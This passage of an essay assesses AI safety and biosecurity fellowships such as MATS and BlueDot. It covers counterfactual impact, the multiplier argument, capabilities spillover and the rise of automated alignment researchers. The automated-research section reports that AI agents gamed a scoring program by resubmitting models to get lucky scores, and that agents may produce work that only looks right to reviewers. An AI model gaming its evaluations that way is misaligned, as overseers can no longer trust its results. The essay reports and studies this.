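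MATS could make a similar comparison from its own records. Its surveys cover only participants, but it also has the names and scores of the applicants it rejected. It could, for example, compare applicants just above and just below the score needed for an application to reach mentors. But most people just above that score still don't get a place. If 5% of them do, and the fellowship raises a person's chance of entering the field by 40 percentage points, the two groups will differ by only two percentage points ($0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.02$). MATS would need thousands of people in each group to detect that.

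The waiting list is more promising. It holds applicants whom mentors ranked too low for an immediate offer. The last person to get an offer and the first who didn't may be almost equally good. MATS could look up both groups after two years and compare their jobs. With about 100 mentors in a round, even one pair per mentor would soon give a useful sample, and the work would require little more than careful online searching.

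A lottery would be even more convincing, because only chance would separate the groups. In winter 2023–24 MATS had 429 applicants, accepted 15% and said that those who narrowly missed out were generally quite talented. It could have filled some places by drawing names from applicants whom mentors considered equally strong. Those who lost would have been no worse off than if a reviewer had chosen between them arbitrarily.

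One round would not be enough. Suppose MATS draws 20 names from 40 and about half of each group later enters the field. The margin of error for the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 31 \text{ percentage points}$$

so only an enormous effect would stand out. After five rounds, with 100 people in each group, it would be about 14 points. That is good enough to detect the kind of effect MATS's supporters believe in, though not to distinguish a small effect from none.

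Programmes that can't turn people away could draw lots for start dates instead. Something similar happened almost by accident when judges queued for Henry Manne's programme. Drawing lots would suit a large online course, whose organisers could compare people who have taken it with people still waiting. Like the study of those judges, this comparison could show only short-term effects.

People who lose a lottery will do something else, and some will join another fellowship, as about one in eight of the fellows in Clay's data had done before their current one. A lottery at MATS would therefore measure how much better MATS is than the next-best option. A donor to MATS needs to know this, but it is less useful to someone asking whether all the fellowships together are worthwhile.

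A lottery can mislead in the other direction if jobs are scarce. Suppose 100 people win a place, 100 lose, and employers have 30 posts for all 200. Without the fellowship, each group would have got 15 posts, but with it the winners get 25 and the losers five. The lottery correctly shows that the fellowship helped the winners, but the field has no more researchers than it would have had otherwise. Finding out whether this happens would require asking employers whether they would have left the posts empty or hired another applicant. Given how many qualified people now apply for each research job, it seems fairly likely that they would have hired another applicant, at least for junior posts.

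### Did the research get better?

Hiring a stronger applicant can still improve the work, even if it doesn't increase the number of researchers. MATS has plenty of evidence that its fellows produce research. By late 2025 they had co-written more than 115 papers, which had over 5,200 citations, or about 45 per paper. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after MATS, though the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post.

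MATS also asked about its own contribution, and 78% of those who answered said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure would be more useful if it separated the two answers, because "possibly" is a weak claim. Only 8% said that MATS had made the work much better. Some named drawbacks, such as time lost to writing a research plan and preparing a talk, or less engineering practice than they would have had in their old job.

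In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors assessed 56 scholars. They thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a leading conference, 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team and 16% could start a new organisation. These were predictions by people who had chosen the scholars and worked with them. More than two years have passed, so MATS could now check how many of the predictions came true and whether the scholars the mentors rated highest did better than the rest.

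None of these figures has a comparison group. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared applicants who scored on either side of the funding line for postdoctoral fellowships from the National Institutes of Health. They found that a fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of roughly 20%. Winners of such competitions often do much better than losers, but much of that gap already existed when they applied. A similar study of MATS might find a real effect that is much smaller than its fellows' achievements suggest.

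Counting papers is also useful only if the papers are worth having. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Coefficient Giving that MATS had helped produce a huge amount of safety research that he was glad existed. A reader of the same essay thought most current alignment research was useless, though they said the same about most work in any field. Citations can't settle this, because they measure attention from other researchers, which both sides agree MATS papers receive.

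A fairer test would ask a panel to judge a mixture of anonymised papers by fellows and by people who narrowly missed a place. The panel should include some judges who doubt the field's usual assumptions. They might disagree about which papers were useful, but it would help a programme to know if its papers appealed only to judges who already shared its views.

The evidence is clearer that programmes affect which questions people study. In winter 2023–24, 52% of MATS scholars' presentations were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. MATS thought this was too much and planned to choose a wider range of mentors. It had about 60 scholars in a field that it estimated at 500 technical researchers, and it worried about unintentionally steering the whole field. A scholar who came for alignment in general may have studied interpretability because the available mentors worked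 on it. The few people at MATS who choose mentors can therefore influence what a noticeable share of new researchers learn first, whether or not the fellowship brings anyone into the field.

### What to measure in biosecurity

None of these headcounts and surveys gives a separate figure for biosecurity. Coefficient Giving asked about global catastrophic risks in general and published no breakdown by field, but the organisations it mentions when describing its respondents work on AI. Applying the results to biosecurity would be a mistake, because people usually enter that field by a different route.

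Even a headcount would be difficult. A virologist may spend one afternoon a week on a project that a defence agency funds, and a hospital planner may prepare for bioterrorism and floods in the same job. Counting only specialists would give a small number, while counting everyone on a biodefence contract would give a very large one that rose and fell with the federal budget.

Job records are easier to find for individual programmes. The 2015 yearbook of the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship names its 28 fellows, so anyone could look up where they work now. But most were already in or near the field, so finding nearly all of them still there would be little evidence that the fellowship worked.

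That fellowship would be better judged by whether it connected people, since that was one of its aims. A researcher could count how many pairs of fellows from different agencies later wrote a paper together, sat on the same committee or hired one another. Twenty-eight people make 378 possible pairs, a much better sample than 28 careers, although the pairs overlap and so are not fully independent. The researcher should compare them with pairs of applicants who narrowly missed a place, because people in the same small profession often meet anyway.

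The study of doctors at the National Institutes of Health is a closer comparison for programmes that try to bring newcomers into biosecurity than anything from alignment, because it concerned biomedical researchers and followed them long enough to see whether they stayed. Brass and colleagues also showed, using records of more than 4,600 graduates of American MD-PhD programmes, that scientists can be tracked for many years after they leave. A biosecurity fellowship with eight people a year would take a long time to build a useful sample alone. Several fellowships could do it sooner if they agreed to ask all applicants the same questions, including those they rejected, and to ask again five and ten years later.

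## Whether recruiting others is worth more than doing the research

A fellowship that adds researchers to a field can still be a poor use of its organisers' time, because some organisers could have done the research themselves. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal compares spending a little time on direct work with spending the same time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for life. The friend's career is worth far more than the lost hours, and recruiting one such friend almost doubles what the recruiter will achieve in a lifetime. People in the field call this the multiplier argument.

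This is why she thinks many people likely to get jobs at places such as Apollo Research, METR or Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by starting a field-building organisation or joining one early. She offers this as a personal view and says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work.

### The argument as a multiplication

The story about the friend depends on four premises: that one person can change another's career, that the recruit is about as good as the recruiter, that the recruit would not have joined the field anyway, and that the work is valuable. The career surveys provide some evidence that programmes influence careers, but much less about who would have joined anyway. In the example, Bergal simply assumes that the friend is talented.

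For a real programme, the premises become numbers:

$$G = n \times e \times a \times q \times t$$

Here $n$ is the number of participants, $e$ is the share who enter the field, and $a$ is the share of those entrants who would not have entered otherwise. $q$ is the average quality of their work compared with the organiser's, and $t$ is the number of years they work. $G$ is the research gained, measured in years of the organiser's own work.

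Suppose one organiser spends a year running a fellowship for 30 people. Forty per cent enter the field, a quarter of those would not have done so otherwise, their work is 60% as good as the organiser's, and each stays for three years. The gain is

$$30 \times 0.4 \times 0.25 \times 0.6 \times 3 = 5.4$$

years of work for one year of organising. If only 5% of the entrants would have stayed away without the fellowship, the gain falls to about 1.1 years, hardly more than the organiser could have produced alone.

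Both figures leave out the other work that recruits and mentors could have done. Recruits might have done something useful with those three years. Mentors give up research time for all 30 participants, including those who never enter the field and those who needed no persuading. At 60 hours per participant, mentoring takes 1,800 hours, or about one working year. The table assumes that the recruits' other work would have been worth a third as much as their work in the field, and that a mentor's year is worth the same as the organiser's.

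| Years of work | A quarter would not have come | One in 20 would not have come |
|---|---|---|
| Research gained | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| After subtracting what recruits would have done instead | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| After subtracting mentors' time | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| After subtracting the organiser's own research | 1.6 | −1.3 |

With these assumptions, the programme breaks even if about 14% of entrants would not have entered the field without it. The alumni surveys are too weak to show whether a typical fellowship is above or below that figure.

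The table may understate the fellowship's value for two reasons. Fellows often do useful work on their mentors' projects, which offsets some of the time spent. The fellowship may also bring people into the field sooner than they would have come anyway. If those 11 or so people enter three months earlier, that adds about 1.7 years before any deductions, which brings the worse case close to breaking even.

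The hardest loss to estimate is the work recruits would otherwise have done. One reader of Bergal's essay had met dozens of people with experience in public health and other good causes who seemed to feel pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills. A supporter of recruitment answered that two doctors from public health now do exceptional work on AI risks. Both accounts can be true, but a funder that supports both fields should consider that when a doctor leaves pandemic planning for AI, biosecurity's loss offsets part of alignment's gain.

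In 2026, 80,000 Hours estimated the effect of BlueDot Impact, which ran courses with a staff of seven. It counted more than 7,000 people reached, nearly 1,000 of whom now worked full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of these people only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot accounted for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. Even if it had employed seven people throughout the five years from 2021, that would be almost three careers per year of staff time, about the same as the three added recruits in the better case above.

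But the 10% is an assumption, and at 1% the same calculation gives about ten careers. Many BlueDot graduates also went through a student group or a fellowship. If someone needed both the course and the fellowship, each programme can truthfully claim the whole career, so adding up these claims across the field would count some people several times. 80,000 Hours is a field-building organisation, so it has a stake in the answer as well as long experience of the work.

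### If everybody recruits

If everyone only recruited more recruiters, no one would do any research, so the multiplier argument can't apply to everyone. Its defenders claim only that field-building has too few people now. Fellowships are training around 2,000 researchers in 2026 and only about 300 people for other roles, so alignment is not close to losing all its researchers to organising.

In *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later ran the Future of Humanity Institute's programme for young researchers, examined when a movement should switch from growth to direct work. He modelled people's awareness of a movement, which publicity raises, and their inclination towards it, which advocacy improves. He concluded that a young movement should give heavy weight to growth when choosing any activity, but that direct work is usually better for a fairly mature one.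 Where people's opinions depend on those around them, he advised avoiding controversy even if it would bring attention.

He also thought direct work could be one of the best ways to recruit people to a subject without a track record, because it shows outsiders that there is something useful to do. The history of cryonics fits this, since its advocates sought publicity before they had much research to show and lost the scientists they most needed. A computer scientist has far more to read about alignment now than in 2005, so one more paper probably does less for recruitment than an early one did.

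Direct work can train people too. 80,000 Hours points out that an academic may teach or supervise dozens of students while doing research, and that SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that never became law, introduced many policymakers to the subject. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agrees with Bergal that the field does too little capacity-building, but he would like researchers to spend more of their time on it. This avoids some of the loss in the table, because the organiser remains a researcher, but it takes up the time of the people who are hardest to replace.

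When a researcher leaves to run a fellowship, the field loses little if the employer's next candidate is nearly as good. But 80,000 Hours believes that the best people achieve far more than their peers and that there is often a wide gap between an employer's first and second choices. It gives this as a reason to search for talent, though the same gap is equally a reason for an outstanding researcher to stay in research. The multiplier argument is therefore strongest for people who would be good at running programmes but only competent at experiments.

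Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, still treats the choice between recruiting and research as open. He described MATS and Redwood as two philosophies for getting more technical safety research done, and thought MATS looked at least competitive. He said that anyone who advised against working on MATS in its early days now looks badly wrong. But few programmes have done as well as MATS, and someone deciding today whether to start one doesn't know whether it will match that success or close after two rounds.

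### Organisers who have never done the research

A programme manager who has never had an experiment fail may struggle to advise someone whose experiment has just failed. Poor advice harms the newcomer, often a year after the programme ends, so the manager may never hear about it. For example, people finish an introductory course believing that a few more courses will make them researchers, then discover how few places there are.

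An organiser who can't judge research also has to rely on people who already have a reputation. This is sensible in a mature science. In a field that doesn't yet know which problems matter, it can produce a generation of researchers who share their mentors' mistakes. The political scientist Scott Page uses an identity from statistics to show the cost. For a group of people who each estimate some number,

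$$\text{group error} = \text{average individual error} - \text{diversity}$$

where the group's estimate is the average of its members' estimates, errors are squared, and diversity is the average squared distance of the members from the group's estimate. Say the right answer is 10. Two people who guess 6 and 8 have an average error of 10, and their joint guess of 7 has an error of 9. Two people who guess 6 and 12 are no more accurate individually, but their joint guess of 9 has an error of only 1. Research agendas aren't numbers that anyone can average, so the identity only suggests why a field might want mentors who disagree.

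In 2023, MATS tried to limit deference by telling fellows to learn their mentors' views without simply adopting them, letting several change mentors when their interests diverged, and housing people from different research groups together. It also leaves most research training to working researchers, which answers the worry about inexperienced managers well but the worry about uniformity less well.

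Some organisers have research experience. Ryan Kidd took part in the MATS pilot while finishing a doctorate in physics, sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and has helped to lead it since late 2022. 80,000 Hours says that people find it easier to move from direct work such as research to field-building than the other way. Someone who is unsure could therefore try research first and lose little. However, a good researcher may lack other skills that an organiser needs, such as the ability to run a conference.

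### Recruits who make AI more powerful

Alignment and AI development use many of the same skills, so a programme meant to reduce the risks of AI may train people who go on to speed up its development. Christopher Clay roughly estimated in 2025 that 4.5% of the fellows he looked up, around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. He had no formal definition of safety work, and the estimate leaves out people on safety teams whose research also improves products, and anyone who joined a company later. It also doesn't separate engineers who make models more capable from staff in areas such as security, or show how many of the 30 would have joined such a company anyway.

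A MATS staff member, replying to Bergal's essay, said that eight former fellows worked on safety for every one who worked on making AI more capable. By that ratio, those working on making AI more capable are 11% of the two groups combined, well above the share in MATS's 2024 alumni survey.

Whether a ratio of eight safety researchers to one capabilities researcher is good enough depends on how much good each safety researcher does and how much harm each capabilities researcher does. In 2023 MATS thought that one more typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten more typical capabilities researchers, because much capabilities work was irrelevant and safety had more easy problems left. The same member of staff now puts the number nearer 100. On either estimate, the programme is clearly worthwhile. The harm would cancel the benefit only if one capabilities researcher did as much harm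 as eight safety researchers do good. That seems unlikely for a typical engineer at a company with thousands of them, but the rare person who founds a company or makes a breakthrough could do far more harm than the average.

MATS also argued that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical fellow was already a graduate student in a technical subject. It paid less than an industry internship and asked applicants hard questions about AI safety, partly to deter people who only wanted a start in AI. But graduate students who would have worked in AI anyway may also have gone into AI safety without MATS, so this argument weakens the case for the program as well as the case against it.

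Some critics point to the people who went on to found AI companies. One reader of Bergal's essay wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely, results of building a community around existential risk, and that if they count, capacity-building has probably done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the community for the companies should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent catastrophe. She doubts that the companies sped up advanced AI so much that, without them, the world would have had enough extra time and used it well. She also thinks a training programme today can hardly speed AI up further, because so much money is already going into it.

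Her point about the present is stronger than her point about the past. AI companies can now recruit engineers without help from an alignment fellowship, but in 2015 a few people and a few million dollars may have mattered a great deal. Nobody can observe what would have happened if those companies had started later or under different founders.

Another reader thought some field-building was predictably very good and some predictably very bad. As a rough test, he looked at where a programme sends people. He favoured programmes that place people where they are rewarded for helping others understand the situation accurately, and distrusted those that mainly place people where they are rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power. A funder could apply this test by asking each programme for its graduates' employers and roles, without having to settle the argument about DeepMind.

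Field-building can also do harm even if no one joins an AI company. Bergal says it can misrepresent the ideas to a wide audience, alienate people who might have been sympathetic, and give influence to people who make the field worse, with the founder of FTX as the obvious example. 80,000 Hours adds that the most capable newcomers may be the easiest to put off, because they have high standards and good alternatives. It thinks one bad impression rarely drives somebody away for good, but admits that people who don't get involved are hard to survey.

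### Dangerous skills in biosecurity

A biosecurity recruit who turns out badly could do far more damage than an alignment recruit who takes the wrong job. Suppose programmes teach 500 people to grow and modify dangerous viruses, and each person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a pandemic, on purpose or by accident. Over 20 years the total risk is

$$500 \times 20 \times 0.000001 = 1\%$$

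If the pandemic would kill ten million people, the programmes would cause 100,000 deaths on average, and they would need to prevent more deaths than that to be worthwhile. The one-in-a-million figure is made up, and nobody has a good estimate of the real probability. But if Bruce Ivins did send the anthrax letters, the risk from trained insiders is real.

Field-builders can reply that many recruits may have learned the dangerous skills anyway, though the same kind of argument is a problem for them elsewhere. Universities teach virology to many people who never hear of a biosecurity fellowship. If only 5% of the 500 got their dangerous skills because of the programmes, the expected toll falls to 5,000. A fellowship for people who already work with dangerous viruses may reduce the risk by teaching them to notice a careless or alarming colleague.

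Most biosecurity work doesn't require such skills. An engineer can test air filters, and a lawyer can draft rules on the sale of synthetic DNA, without learning to grow a virus. Recruiters can avoid most of this harm by choosing what they train people to do. Alignment programmes have less choice, because most of their job is teaching people to train and examine language models.

### When most of the research is useless

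Some people in AI safety think that most current alignment research achieves nothing. If they are right, recruiting researchers is less valuable, but so is doing the research oneself, and by the same proportion. If nine papers in ten are useless, those odds apply both to the paper an organiser gives up writing and to the papers her recruits write, so the ratio between their expected values stays the same. Pessimism about the research is therefore more a reason to avoid both jobs, or to change the research, than to choose research over recruiting.

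The calculation favours direct work when the organiser is unusually good at telling useful problems from useless ones, because $q$ would then be far below 0.6. If $q$ were 0.2, the better case would yield 1.8 years instead of 5.4, and only 0.2 years after the deductions for mentors and alternative work.

The reader who called most alignment research useless still wanted more people in the field. He thought most of their influence came from helping others understand what was at stake, and from work that might help governments or companies coordinate. On his view, recruiting still multiplies a person's impact, but a programme's organisers should look for writers and negotiators as well as programmers, and shouldn't measure its success by the papers it produces.

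### How much time recruits will have

The three years in the worked example are partly a guess about AI. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord argued for early movement-building in work to reduce existential risks of every kind. People see distant dangers poorly, so specialised research may address the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved later with better tools. Recruits and money can go wherever they turn out to be needed. Ord thought an hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, and that specific research done early might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He expected growth to level off once the people who were easiest to reach had joined. He also warned that growing too quickly could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

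Ord's advice on AI assumed that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050. The earlier date is now only 14 years away, and many people in the field expect such systems much sooner. By Ord's reasoning, alignment should have shifted some effort from growth to research. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that early arrival is worth preparing for even if it is unlikely, because nobody will have time to prepare later.

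In the worked example, the three added recruits produce 1.2 years' worth of research per calendar year, after the deduction for alternative work. They need about 20 months to make up for the year the organiser spent and the year the mentors spent. If AI systems can do the recruits' jobs before then, the organiser should have stayed in research.

A reader of Bergal's essay guessed that half of the people who started studying or working on AI safety in the following year would always lag behind the best AI systems at research. He expected AI to overtake top human experts by about 2028, and said he would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

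### What automated researchers can already do

Experiments with AI research agents make that worry more concrete. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten known faults in AI models, including deception, flattering agreement with users, and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, a model that Anthropic sells. They read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. Then they read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

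A method's score was the share of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one that it closed, so a method that raised a model from 40% to 70% on a test scored 50%. Methods that noticeably damaged the model's general ability didn't count. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals closed 20%. This comparison overstates the difference because the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human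 one.

The comparison was also unequal, because each person submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per fault. The highest of 150 noisy scores will be partly due to luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer test would give the researchers the same two days to run experiments and revise their ideas.

Another result is less favourable to training programmes. Chen and colleagues started the agents from a human researcher's idea in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well. For this kind of problem, ideas from a researcher with a couple of years' experience seem to have added little. But the agents depended on earlier human work. On the flattery problem, 98% of their methods built on one published technique.

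An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. The $27,000 spent on the stipend and computing for one MATS fellow in summer 2026 would pay for about 6,750 agent-hours. The agents' work would be worth much less without someone to check it, since 39 of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance.

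All of this concerned faults that people already knew how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes work of this kind from tasks where even experts can't reliably recognise a good answer, such as deciding whether a set of test results shows that a new model is safe. If several reassuring experiments share one mistaken assumption, someone who treats them as independent will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, fear that AI agents will make errors people are unlikely to spot, because training rewards the agents for research that looks right to human reviewers.

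In the early stages of automation, they expect people to keep choosing the goals, judging what experiments imply and combining the evidence. These are jobs for experienced researchers. A newcomer usually begins by running experiments on someone else's question, which is close to what the agents do for $4 an hour. That could make junior recruits less valuable just as the field needs more senior ones. Most senior researchers learned their judgement by running experiments, and nobody has shown that people can learn it by supervising agents instead.

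### Under a year, or a different job

Bergal's main answer is that recruits become useful quickly. She says she has often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, so most programmes would be worthwhile even if advanced AI came very soon. She accepts that short timelines count against work with secondary-school students, though another reader said that some of them also do useful work within a year. These impressions are based on people who succeeded. A programme could test the impressions by recording how long each participant takes to produce work that an outside expert finds useful.

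Fellowships have supplied some of the people who are automating the work. Chen did the August study in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The lead researcher on *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which describes an agent that repairs safety failures in language models, did that work in the same programme. Fellows aren't always newcomers, but a recruit who helps to build such a tool may get years of research done in months. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that alignment had far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If agents take over the routine experiments, one capable recruit could pursue several of those directions at once.

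Automation also threatens some jobs less than others. The reader who expected newcomers to fall behind agreed that his argument applied much less to policy and communications, where officials may want to question a person they trust. 80,000 Hours thinks the social and entrepreneurial skills that field-builders learn will be hard to automate too. This suggests shifting recruitment towards experienced people and work that depends on trust. The case for a long series of junior research programmes is weaker than it was in 2022, when a recruit could expect to run useful experiments for many years.

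Automation should replace biosecurity workers more slowly than alignment researchers. AI systems can already help to analyse genetic sequences or draft a policy paper, but somebody still has to collect sewage samples, fit air filters and persuade a health ministry to pay for them. Biosecurity workers also take longer to train. If the field has ten years before engineered pandemics become much easier to cause, a student who needs six years for a doctorate will contribute for four of them, while a hospital engineer who needs one year to learn about airborne disease will contribute for nine.

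Faster AI progress could help attackers and so shorten those ten years, which is a reason to recruit people who are nearly ready. But biosecurity may have no single deadline after which new people stop being useful. Natural outbreaks will continue, and Ord thought the next century might well carry more existential risk than this one. A biologist who arrives too late for one danger can still work on the next, so early recruitment keeps more of its value in biosecurity than in alignment, if somebody pays for the jobs.
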